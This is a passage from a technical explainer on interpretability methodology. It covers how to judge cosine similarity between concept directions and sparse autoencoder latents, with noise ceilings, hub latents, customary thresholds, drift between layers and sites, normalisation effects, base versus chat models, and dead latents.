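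$$s \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2q} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q}} = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{1+s}}$$

A split-half cosine of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.82. The ceiling is much higher because it compares the full-sample direction with a noise-free one, whereas the split-half cosine compares two noisy directions, each estimated from half the data.

The same calculation is common in psychology and neuroscience. The step from $s$ to $2s/(1+s)$ is the Spearman–Brown correction, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes for repeated brain recordings. The square root comes from test theory, where an observed score correlates with the true score at the square root of its reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this result for human ratings.

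*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared 256 harmful prompts with 256 harmless ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The split-half cosine ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers, which puts the ceiling above 0.99. Varshney derived a formula for the split-half cosine that assumes evenly spread noise. It predicted the measured values to within 0.001 even though real activations are uneven, because it depends only on the total variance.

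Subtler contrasts do much worse. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions from 60 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages per language. When they split the pairs into halves, they kept all the pairs on a given topic in the same half, because the halves could otherwise agree just from sharing topics. The ranges below cover four models, and the ceilings are calculated from the formula.

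| Language | Split-half cosine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.43 to 0.76 |

For the model with the lowest Yoruba result, a classifier predicted sentiment correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore represented sentiment to some extent, but 60 pairs were too few to estimate its direction precisely. For this model, a best match of 0.35 in Yoruba would be about as good as one of 0.75 in English.

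A high split-half cosine does not prove that the direction captures the intended concept. In one layer of one model, Said and colleagues found that the directions from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine of 0.94, but the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. The ceiling applies only to the true difference between the two sets of texts, which includes every unintended difference.

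Dividing the best match's cosine by the ceiling gives a rough estimate of what the cosine would be with unlimited examples. If the best match is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.82, the estimate is 0.61. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar reasoning when it compares the cosine between two mean-difference directions with split-half values rather than with 1. With an SAE, however, the best-matching latent may have been selected partly because it happens to lie close to the error, so the corrected figure tends to be too high, especially when several latents were close behind. Choosing the latent with one half of the examples and measuring its cosine with the other half removes this bias, but the ceiling is then the lower one for half the data, $\sqrt{s}$.

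### The GPT-2 census and its hub latents

In the July 2026 census of GPT-2 small in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, only 7 of 83 concepts reached the cosine threshold of 0.5. Latent 14149 was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, at absolute cosines from 0.30 to 0.70.

All eight cosines are far above the 0.16 that the simple formula gives, but that isn't enough to count them as real matches, even weak ones. Just four latents were the nearest match for 22 of the 83 concepts. If each concept's nearest latent had been drawn uniformly at random from the 24,576, the expected number of pairs of concepts sharing a latent would be about 0.14, so even one shared latent would have been unlikely. Some of the same latents also recurred as nearest matches in earlier batches of 33 and 48 concepts.

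Latents like these are hubs, close to many directions at once. They make a concept look as though it has its own latent when its direction is only close to a hub. Since 0.70 is above the threshold, at least one of the seven successes was a match with latent 14149, which was also the nearest match for seven other concepts. Someone who had tested only that concept would have seen a cosine of 0.70 and had no reason to doubt the match. Hubs also raise the chance level, because an unrelated direction only has to be close to one of them to match.

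The paper doesn't identify the cause, but noise is a plausible one. If latent 14149 lies near a direction that holds a large share of the variance, then with only eight prompts on each side, the two averages will often differ along that direction by chance. The difference will be positive for some concepts and negative for others, and both signs do appear in the census. If noise is the cause, the cosines with 14149 should shrink as the number of prompts grows, and their signs should often flip between one half of the prompts and the other. If the concept directions really share a component, the cosines would persist with more prompts and keep the same signs in both halves.

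The small number of prompts also lowers the ceiling. Going from 256 examples a side to 8 multiplies the squared error by 32. For the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts that Varshney measured, this would lower the ceiling from above 0.99 to between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the layer. If the two classes were half as far apart, the ceiling with eight prompts a side would be between 0.64 and 0.84. These figures come from a different model, and the ceiling for GPT-2 small could be higher or lower. But with a ceiling of 0.64, a latent whose true cosine with the concept was 0.7 would typically have a measured cosine of 0.45, which is below the bar. Some of the 76 concepts below the bar may be there for this reason, so the census is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks latents for them.

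### Where 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 come from

Most papers compare the cosine with a fixed threshold, most commonly, I think, 0.7. This value makes sense in its original setting, where Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that the distribution of cosines had two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for fairly unrelated pairs. They chose 0.7 to separate the two groups, and required both the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine of a pair to pass it.

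In one of Paulo and Belrose's matched pairs, with a cosine of 0.75, both latents responded to percentage signs. In another, at 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. These examples somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because below 0.7 Paulo and Belrose picked pairs in which one latent had a good explanation and the other a bad one.

Later papers apply the 0.7 threshold differently. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as paired if the cosine for its decoder vector alone passes 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses decoder vectors alone, and allows several latents to share the same counterpart. Zhang and Wang count two latents in one dictionary as redundant at a cosine of 0.7, a threshold they take from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs.

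All of these compare one latent with another. A mean difference is harder to match because it contains every average difference between two sets of texts, so one latent seldom accounts for most of it. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports cosines between mean differences for various instructions and the latents chosen for the same instructions in Gemma 2. The cosines were 0.49 for writing in capitals, 0.50 for lower case, 0.45 for JSON (a data format), between 0.30 and 0.52 for eight languages, and 0.10 for limits on length. For step-by-step reasoning they were 0.22 in the 2B model and 0.35 in the 9B model. The latents were chosen by their activations, so a search by cosine might have found closer ones. Still, all 14 values are well below 0.7, even those for instructions as concrete as writing in Italian.

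A cosine threshold of 0.9 suits artificial models, where the researcher knows the true directions exactly and the cosine can reach 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses 0.9 for such models but lowers the threshold to 0.5 for GPT-2 small, because directions computed from prompts are only estimates of the true ones.

High cosines, like low ones, need to be compared with a ceiling, which is the cosine between estimates of the same direction from two halves of the data. Varshney compared a refusal direction in a normal model with the same direction after compressing the model's weights to 4 bits each. The cosine was 0.965, which would pass any customary threshold. But the ceiling in the compressed model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so Varshney concluded that compression had rotated the direction.

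A threshold of 0.4 is harder to trace to an experiment. The best argument for it is that it is well above the simple chance level in any model as wide as GPT-2 small, yet mean differences can realistically reach it, as they do for seven of the 12 instructions in the Gemma comparison. But 0.4 is barely above chance in the 128-dimensional model, and some hub latents in the GPT-2 census have cosines well above it.

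The square of the cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along the latent. This share is 16% at a cosine of 0.4, 49% at 0.7 and 81% at 0.9. A direction made up equally of two perpendicular features has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject both even with perfect data.

There is also some evidence that latents with closer decoder vectors have more similar meanings. Zhang and Wang studied 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second model turned the explanations into vectors. Zhang and Wang then compared how similar the explanations were in meaning with the cosine between the decoder vectors. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, had a median of about 0.43 across the SAEs and was positive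 in 130 of them.

The relationship is real but moderate. The average similarity of the explanations rose steadily with the cosine, but individual pairs varied a lot around the average. Some of this scatter must come from the explanations, which were short and sometimes wrong, so the underlying relationship may be stronger. The result is also for pairs of latents, and directions computed as mean differences could behave differently. It supports using the cosine to rank candidates, but gives little reason to treat 0.69 and 0.71 differently. Someone with a new concept direction can do a similar check by reading the texts that activate the ten latents with the highest cosines, to see whether the texts are more relevant to the concept when the cosine is higher.

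## Why the same concept points in different directions at different sites

A concept direction is specific to the site where it was computed. The same medical and general texts give different mean-difference directions at layers 8 and 20 of a model, and the two can be far apart even if the model represents medicine well at both layers. A direction from one site can therefore score only 0.2 against another site's SAE, even if that SAE has an excellent latent for the concept. Comparing the score with the chance level and the estimation ceiling will not reveal the problem, because both are calculated on the assumption that the direction and the dictionary come from the same site.

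### When a cross-site cosine means anything

The cosine between directions from two sites is defined only if both vectors have the same number of entries. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 entries per token and the attention heads together produce 2,048, so trying to compute a cosine between the two gives an error.

It is worse when two unrelated sites happen to have the same number of entries. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) writes out the attention step in Llama 3. The layer puts the heads' results side by side in one long vector, multiplies that vector by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the long vector, before the matrix. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads with 64 entries each give 768 entries, which is exactly the width of the stream. A cosine between a residual direction and a feature from before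 the matrix would look like any other cosine, but the fifth entry of one vector has nothing to do with the fifth entry of the other. Multiplying the decoder vector by $W_O$ fixes this, because the product is what the latent contributes to the attention output. (Gemma 2 normalises the product before adding it to the stream, so there one more step remains.)

A similar mistake is easy to make with transcoders, which people often use alongside SAEs. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, a transcoder takes in the stream just after the pre-MLP normalisation and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its encoder vectors therefore belong to the MLP's input site, and its decoder vectors to the output site. A mean difference has to be computed from MLP outputs if it is to be compared with the decoder vectors, even though the transcoder doesn't take those outputs as input.

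Separately trained models can also have different directions for the same concept, even when their widths match. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several models of GPT-2 small's size that differed only in their random seed. After Oskin aligned two of them by the directions that produce their output words, their internal concept directions were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. The cosine between a concept direction from one such model and an SAE feature from the other would therefore not show whether the two represent the same concept.

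The cosine between directions at two sites is informative when the sites share coordinates, meaning that a vector the network left unchanged would have the same entries at both. This is true of the residual stream at two depths, of the stream and the outputs that a layer adds to it, and roughly of a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it. But even when sites share coordinates, the network usually changes the vector between them.

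### How a layer's contributions add up

The stream after a layer is the stream before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. Averages respect addition, so averaging this equation over the positive examples and over the negative ones, then subtracting, gives the same equation for mean differences:

$$v_i^{\text{res}} = v_{i-1}^{\text{res}} + v_i^{\text{att}} + v_i^{\text{mlp}}$$

Here $v_i^{\text{res}}$ is the mean difference in the residual stream after layer $i$, and the last two terms are the mean differences in the two outputs. The equation holds for any set of texts, as long as all four terms use the same tokens.

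Suppose that in two dimensions the mean difference before the layer is (10, 0), attention adds nothing, and the MLP adds (0, 3). The difference after the layer is then (10, 3), with length 10.44. An SAE trained on the MLP output might have a feature along (0, 1). Its cosine with the MLP's mean difference is 1, but its cosine with the residual direction after the layer is only 3/10.44, or 0.29. The second cosine is low only because the residual stream already contained a larger difference from earlier layers.

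When the difference the MLP adds is perpendicular to the difference already in the stream, the cosine between the MLP's difference and the sum depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. The cosine is 0.71 if they are equally long and 0.95 if the MLP's is three times as long. It can be much lower when many layers contribute. A 12-layer model makes 24 contributions to the stream, and if all of them were perpendicular to each other and equally long, each would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{24}$, about 0.20, with their sum.

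A layer can also move a concept to a new direction. If the MLP adds (−10, 3) to the same starting difference of (10, 0), it cancels the old direction and leaves (0, 3). The MLP's output again has a cosine of 0.29 with the resulting residual direction, but now the MLP is responsible for everything that remains. If the MLP instead adds (−4, 0), the residual difference shrinks to (6, 0) and the cosine is −1, so the MLP weakens the concept without removing it. The cosine between the MLP's direction and the residual direction is the same in the first two of these three cases, even though the MLP has a very different effect in each.

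The lengths can distinguish the two cases. We can measure each term's contribution by taking the dot product of each term on the right with $v_i^{\text{res}}$ and dividing by the squared length of $v_i^{\text{res}}$. The results add up to 1. In the first case, the earlier stream accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the final difference, and the MLP for 8%. In the second case, the earlier stream accounts for 0% and the MLP for 100%.

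The equation is also a good test of the code. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, at least one of the vectors was not taken from the site it is labelled with. In Gemma 2, for instance, each attention and MLP block ends with a normalisation step, and Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs on the output after that step. If the code reads the MLP output before it, the equation will not balance.

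### From one layer to the next

Even when both sites are in the residual stream, the direction turns with depth. Oskin measured how far a whole set of concept directions moved from each layer to the next in the GPT-2-sized models, and found a turn of about 29 degrees per layer (a cosine of 0.87). Most of the turn was common to all the concepts. Oskin fitted a single rotation to about 250,000 ordinary activations, without using the concepts, and it predicted the concept directions one layer later with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no change.

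This rotation is consistent with the additive equation. Oskin approximates what a layer adds to an activation $h$ by a matrix product $Ah$, so a mean difference $v$ becomes $v + Av$. If $Av$ is partly perpendicular to $v$, the sum points in a new direction. In two dimensions, a layer that adds (0, 0.55) to a difference of (1, 0) turns it by 29 degrees. Only a special kind of matrix would stretch directions without turning the set as a whole, and the matrices Oskin measured were close to arbitrary ones in this respect.

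*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports similar numbers in larger models. It computes mean differences for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, in four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. If each layer turned the direction independently of the previous turn, the cosines would multiply, and 0.89 per layer would give 0.63 after four layers and 0.31 after ten. The measured values four layers apart ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, so multiplying is a decent rule of thumb, though its estimates tend to be slightly low.

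Gangloff also built 20 fake concepts from randomly chosen texts, and they drifted at the same rate as the real ones, so the drift is a general property of the stream. A cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers is also no evidence that a direction represents anything, because the same texts go through every layer and the sampling error in the averages carries over from one layer to the next along with the concept.

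*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found faster drift. It divided the depth of 29 models into zones, each around a layer where the positive and negative examples were especially well separated, and computed mean differences for 17 concepts. The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285, ignoring sign, and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. Estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. This doesn't contradict Gangloff's result, because the zones are long, with only about two per concept in each model. The average cosine across the single step at the end of a zone was 0.828, excluding cases where the model had no further layer to compare.

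Comparing directions within a single layer avoids drift across layers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared steering directions for risk-taking from nine extraction methods. They computed the cosines between directions within each layer, then averaged them over layers.

A concept's relations to other concepts are much more stable across layers than its direction. When Gangloff compared the full table of similarities between concepts at one layer with the table at another, the two agreed at 0.98 to 0.99. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 171 emotions. In Gemma-4-E4B, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.73. But the axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions changed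 direction, and even between adjacent layers its cosine was at most about 0.55 in absolute value. The evidence for this change is weaker than Gangloff's, because the study used only nine stories per emotion and took the axis from a principal component, which can change abruptly when two components are nearly equal in size. Still, both studies suggest that a low cosine between layers is weak evidence that the later layer no longer represents the concept.

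### How far a match carries over

A concept direction from one layer can still match the right latent in the next, despite the drift. With a cosine of 0.83 to 0.90 between the two layers' directions, a latent that matched perfectly at its own layer would have that same cosine with the direction from one layer away. Of the usual thresholds, only 0.9 would reject it.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, give some evidence that layers share features. They trained a single SAE on activations from every layer of a model, and it reconstructed them about as well as SAEs trained on one layer each. In their results, activations at adjacent layers were more similar in larger models, and most latents fired at several layers across 10 million tokens.

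On any one prompt, however, most latents fired at only a single layer, although Lawson and colleagues had expected them to switch on at some depth and stay on. They then applied a tuned lens, a learned transformation that brings each layer's activations closer to the final layer's coordinates. If drift were only a change of coordinates, undoing it should have kept latents active across more layers, but there was no clear increase. This is some evidence that layers change the content of the residual stream as well as its orientation. It isn't decisive, because a tuned lens is trained to match the model's predictions and may not undo the rotations that Oskin and Gangloff measured.

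Similar activations at two sites are also weaker evidence of a shared concept direction than they appear. An activation includes everything the residual stream carries forward about a token, such as its identity and position, and the mean difference for one concept may be a small part of that. The concept's direction can therefore change a lot between sites while the activations stay nearly the same.

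A few directions stay aligned across distant layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), three steering vectors for Gemma-3 12B had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, even though they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41 and from different kinds of cue in the prompt. A fourth vector was unaligned with them. The paper also found that a vector trained on one dataset could work on a second without aligning with the vector trained on that second dataset, so a difference in direction does not rule out a similar effect on the output.

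Gangloff found that in all four models, the cosines between layers fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. This suggests that using a direction from two layers away is riskier when one of these boundaries lies between the two layers.

### Features linked across layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M

Droste and colleagues tested whether decoder cosines can reveal which features affect each other across a layer. They used three SAEs for Pythia-160M, trained on the residual stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8 and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples of latents, one from each SAE, in which the first two together predict the third. To test a triple, they found tokens on which the first two latents were active, removed the MLP latent's contribution, and ran the changed stream through the last SAE. They counted a link as strong if the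 third latent's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong link. In 88.0% of these, the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the other latents, so a cosine search with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed the link. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4.

A high cosine was a fairly reliable sign of a link. When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the triples had a strong link, compared with 14.5% of all the triples tested. In these cases the MLP probably writes the target feature into the stream directly. But only 2,254 strong links, about 6% of the total, had a cosine that high, so a low cosine is nearly useless for judging whether a link exists.

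| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong links | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The Gemma-3-4B result is weaker, and Droste and colleagues present it as a preliminary check. They tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples for this model. A list of the 30,000 triples with the highest cosines between MLP latent and target would have included 68.2% of the strong links, compared with only 13.8% for a list based on the cosine between the earlier residual latent and the target.

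There are three reasons not to apply the 88% figure directly to concept directions. A causal link between two features does not mean that they represent the same concept. A latent for "Paris" may help to activate a latent for "France", but there is no reason to expect their decoder vectors to match. The ranking also favoured triples in which two latents together predicted more than either did alone, and pairwise cosine should do worst on those triples. Two standard deviations may also be a low threshold, because a latent that is zero on nearly all tokens has a small standard deviation.

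The misses also have a simple geometric explanation. Removing the MLP latent's contribution changes the target's input by the dot product of that contribution with the target's encoder vector, but Droste and colleagues compared the contribution with the target's decoder vector. Encoder and decoder vectors often point in quite different directions, so an MLP feature can have a large effect on the target despite a low decoder cosine. It would be useful to test how many of the missing links the encoder cosine would recover.

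The finding does show that, even across a single layer, a low cosine between a feature in the MLP output and a feature in the residual stream is not evidence that they are unrelated. Determining whether they are related requires comparing when they fire or intervening on one of them.

### Before and after normalisation

Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square and then multiplies every entry by a learned number called a gain:

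$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

The gain has one entry per dimension (*How can representation dimension dominate structurally pruned LLMs?*, 2025). If we ignore the division for now, the gain turns a mean difference $v$ into a vector with entries $g_j v_j$. If $v$ is (1, 1) and the gains are 1 and 3, the result is (1, 3), and its cosine with $v$ is 0.89. With gains of 1 and 10, the cosine is 0.77.

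The general formula is short. Give each dimension a weight equal to its share of the squared length of $v$, and let $c$ be the weighted standard deviation of the gains divided by their weighted mean. If that mean is positive, then

$$\cos(v,\; g \odot v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

where $g \odot v$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Equal gains give $c = 0$ and no rotation. Gains that typically deviate from their mean by half its size give 0.89, and gains that deviate by its full size give 0.71. The gains are among the model's published weights, so anyone can compute this number for a particular direction in a moment. The ones to worry about are directions that lie mostly in a few dimensions with unusual gains.

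Dividing by the root mean square adds a second, usually smaller effect. The root mean square differs from token to token, so we cannot correct for it using the mean difference alone. Lieberum and colleagues also scaled the training activations for each SAE by a single fixed number, but this needs no correction because they later adjusted the SAE's weights to work with the original activations.

### Token position

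Two directions from the same layer share the same coordinates, but they can still differ if they come from different tokens, because the activations represent different content. At the last token of a question, a model may already be representing the answer, while at earlier tokens it mostly represents the words of the question.

Gangloff tested both options on texts of up to 200 words. With the last token's activation, the concept directions separated texts on their concept from other texts with an AUROC of roughly 0.72 to 0.79 over the middle layers. With the average over all tokens, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97. Much of the improvement came from vocabulary, since averaging the tokens' initial embeddings, before any processing by the model, already gave 0.90 to 0.91. A direction averaged over tokens may therefore match latents for the words that typically accompany a concept, while a direction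 from the last token may match quite different latents.

Most SAEs are trained on nearly every position, so either choice is legitimate. Lieberum and colleagues left out only padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The beginning marker needs care because in many models its activation has a far larger norm than any other. Although this activation is the same in every text, it doesn't cancel if all tokens are pooled and the positive and negative texts differ in average length. For example, if the positive texts average 50 tokens and the negative ones 100, the marker makes up 2% of the positive tokens and 1% of the negative ones, so 1% of its activation remains after the subtraction. If the marker's activation has a hundred times the norm of an ordinary one, the remainder is as large as an ordinary activation and could easily swamp the concept. An SAE trained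 without the marker is unlikely to have a latent that matches this remainder. The simplest remedy is to leave out the tokens that the SAE's developers left out.

### Base and chat models

Developers usually train SAEs on a base model, but users often want to study the chat model made from it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs for six base models work on the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction was only about 7 to 9% worse. Most activations had hardly changed, but for 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth, the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9.

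They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and tried to rebuild it from the base SAE's decoder vectors. They chose the latents that fired more on harmful than on harmless instructions, and fitted the best non-negative combination of their decoder vectors.

| Latents used | Chosen from the chat model's activations | Chosen from the base model's activations |
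|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The values are cosines with the refusal direction. Even 64 latents reached a cosine of only about 0.5, and a single latent was near zero. Galichin and colleagues chose the latents by activation, so a direct search by cosine might have found a closer one. Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same in both columns, so it matters a lot to run the texts through the right model, even when the dictionary stays the same.

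When Galichin and colleagues removed the direction with a cosine of 0.51 from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from about 1.0 to about 0.1. Surprisingly, this was about the same drop as when they removed the full refusal direction, so the base SAE contained most of what mattered for behaviour. It is less clear why the rest of the direction was missing. Fine-tuning could have moved it outside what the dictionary can represent, or it may involve many more than 64 latents. They also read the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template, which could be unlike anything in the SAE's training text. A dictionary trained on the chat model would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they did not try to rebuild the refusal direction with one.

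*SHIFT* (2026) provides a more direct measurement for image models. It compared directions for nudity computed separately in two versions of the image generator Flux.1. Their cosine averaged 0.709 over 19 blocks of the network, with a minimum of 0.537. The corresponding figure for a different concept was 0.251, although random directions would have given about 0. The correspondence between the versions is therefore real, but a cosine of about 0.25 would have appeared even for the wrong concept, so a cosine between sites needs a baseline from other concepts, just as a match with a latent does.

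### What a cross-site score can rule out

It is possible to calculate how much a cross-site score reveals about the match at the SAE's own site. Let $a$ be the concept direction at site A and $b$ the concept direction at site B, both scaled to length one. Let $d$ be a feature direction from an SAE at site B. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, and $\beta$ the angle between $b$ and $d$, each of the other two vectors can be split into a part along $b$ and a part perpendicular to it:

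$$a = \cos\alpha\; b + \sin\alpha\; p \qquad\qquad d = \cos\beta\; b + \sin\beta\; q$$

where $p$ and $q$ have length one and are perpendicular to $b$. Multiplying out gives

$$a \cdot d = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta\,(p \cdot q)$$

Since $p \cdot q$ is a cosine, it lies between −1 and 1, so

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) \;\le\; a \cdot d \;\le\; \cos(\alpha - \beta)$$

Suppose the directions at sites A and B are 70 degrees apart, and B's direction is 30 degrees from the SAE feature. B's direction then has a cosine of 0.87 with the feature, which is excellent for a mean difference. A's direction could be anywhere from 40 to 100 degrees from the same feature, so its cosine could be anything from −0.17 to 0.77. It will be near $\cos 70° \times \cos 30°$, or 0.30, if the parts of A's direction and the feature that are perpendicular to B's direction are unrelated, which is a reasonable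 guess in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Someone who had only that score would probably conclude that the SAE has no good latent for the concept.

The same inequality applies to any three vectors, so the cross-site score and the cosine between the two sites' directions together also limit the same-site score.

| Cosine between the directions at A and B | Score of A's direction against the feature | Possible score of B's direction |
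|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.79 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.25 to 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.39 |

In the first row, the cross-site score is almost uninformative. In the second, a strong match one layer away guarantees at least a moderate match at the SAE's own site. The last two rows show that a weak cross-site match rules out a good match at the SAE's own site only when the two directions are nearly identical. If the best match in the whole dictionary is 0.20 and the two directions have a cosine of 0.90, which is typical of adjacent layers, some latent could still reach 0.61 at the SAE's own site.

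### The same-site control

The remedy is to recompute the concept direction at the site where the SAE reads activations. This takes one more run of the same texts through the model, saving the activations at that site for the same tokens. The dictionary search then uses the new direction.

A cross-site comparison should include three numbers: the original direction's best match, the new direction's best match, and the cosine between the two directions. If the original direction's best match is 0.25, the new one's is 0.65, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.35, the site explains the weak match. If the best matches are 0.25 and 0.28 and the cosine between the directions is 0.95, the weak match has another cause. Checking whether both searches return the same latent also helps, because a general-purpose hub could produce similar scores at both sites.

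The control should use the same texts at both sites, because it tests what changing the site did to this particular direction, including its sampling error. If the claim is about how far the concept itself moves, the directions should come from separate halves of the texts. Otherwise the shared error raises the cosine, as it did for Gangloff's fake concepts.

When the original texts are unavailable, for example because someone published only the vector, a rotation between the two sites can be used to estimate the missing direction. Gangloff fitted a rotation on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the rest. For sites four layers apart, the predictions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true directions, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the unrotated directions. Oskin's version requires no concept directions, only ordinary text and access to the model. Since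 a rotation can miss changes the layers make to a particular concept, a weak match after rotating is less conclusive than a strong one.

The control removes the mismatch between sites, but the SAE at the new site may have a different number of working latents or a worse reconstruction than the SAE at another layer. If the same-site score is still low, the dictionary is the next thing to check.

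## Dead latents and concepts the dictionary never learned

A search at the right site can still fail if the SAE has no latent for the concept. In large dictionaries, many latents never become usable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were alive. Even if every latent works, a dictionary can lack a concept because of its training data, size or random starting weights.

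### How a latent dies

A latent's pre-activation is the number its encoder computes before setting low values to zero. In a ReLU SAE, the latent fires when this number is above zero. If it is below zero on every token, the latent has no effect on the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights wouldn't alter the training loss. The gradient, which measures how such changes affect the loss, is therefore zero, so training leaves the latent's weights unchanged.

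In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also die if *k* other latents have higher pre-activations on every input. The SAE sets its output to zero, so the latent gets no gradient. JumpReLU SAEs have a similar problem with latents that never reach their learned thresholds.

Simon and colleagues found that many dead latents are already dead before training starts. Suppose the first entry of every activation is about 1,000, while the other entries vary around zero by about 1. If a latent's random starting weight on the first entry is 0.01, that entry adds 10 to the latent's input on every token and the latent fires on everything, whereas a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10 every time. The other entries typically add or subtract only about 1 in total, which is too little to offset the −10, so the latent with the negative weight almost never fires.

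Latents can also die later, for example when the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that once some latents account for the common patterns, the rest may have little left to improve.

### What counts as dead

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples, because in their tests the count had levelled off by then. The survey gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example threshold, which also counts latents that fire occasionally as dead.

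The choice of definition can greatly change the share of dead latents. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, a blog post, describes an SAE with 16,384 latents for a one-layer model. None of the latents was truly dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, so the share of dead latents is 0% by the first definition and about 60% by the survey's threshold.

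Nearly all of these rare latents had encoder vectors pointing the same way (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average), but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of the latents fired together. Removing the group barely affected how well the SAE could stand in for the original activations. They would still make up 60% of the candidates in a cosine search, and the post found no interpretable pattern in any of them.

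A firing-rate threshold can also discard useful latents, because a latent for a rare disease or an obscure programming language should fire rarely. A rarely firing latent that matches the concept direction well is worth testing on texts about the concept before it is labeled dead.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the text used to test it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training documents nor the training queries. That definition makes sense for a medical search engine, but a latent for football could fire on none of those texts and still fire on text about football.

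Other tests use only the weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, compute an alignment score for each latent, the dot product of its encoder vector $e$ with its decoder vector $d$. To see why it should be about 1, imagine an SAE with one latent, no biases and a single activation $x$ to reconstruct. A perfect reconstruction requires

$$x = (e \cdot x)\, d$$

so $x$ must be a multiple of $d$. Replacing $x$ with $d$ times some number, and cancelling that number, leaves $e \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs the scores form two groups, with many latents well aligned and a substantial minority near zero. Across latents, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a second SAE, but only 0.32 with how interpretable the latent was.

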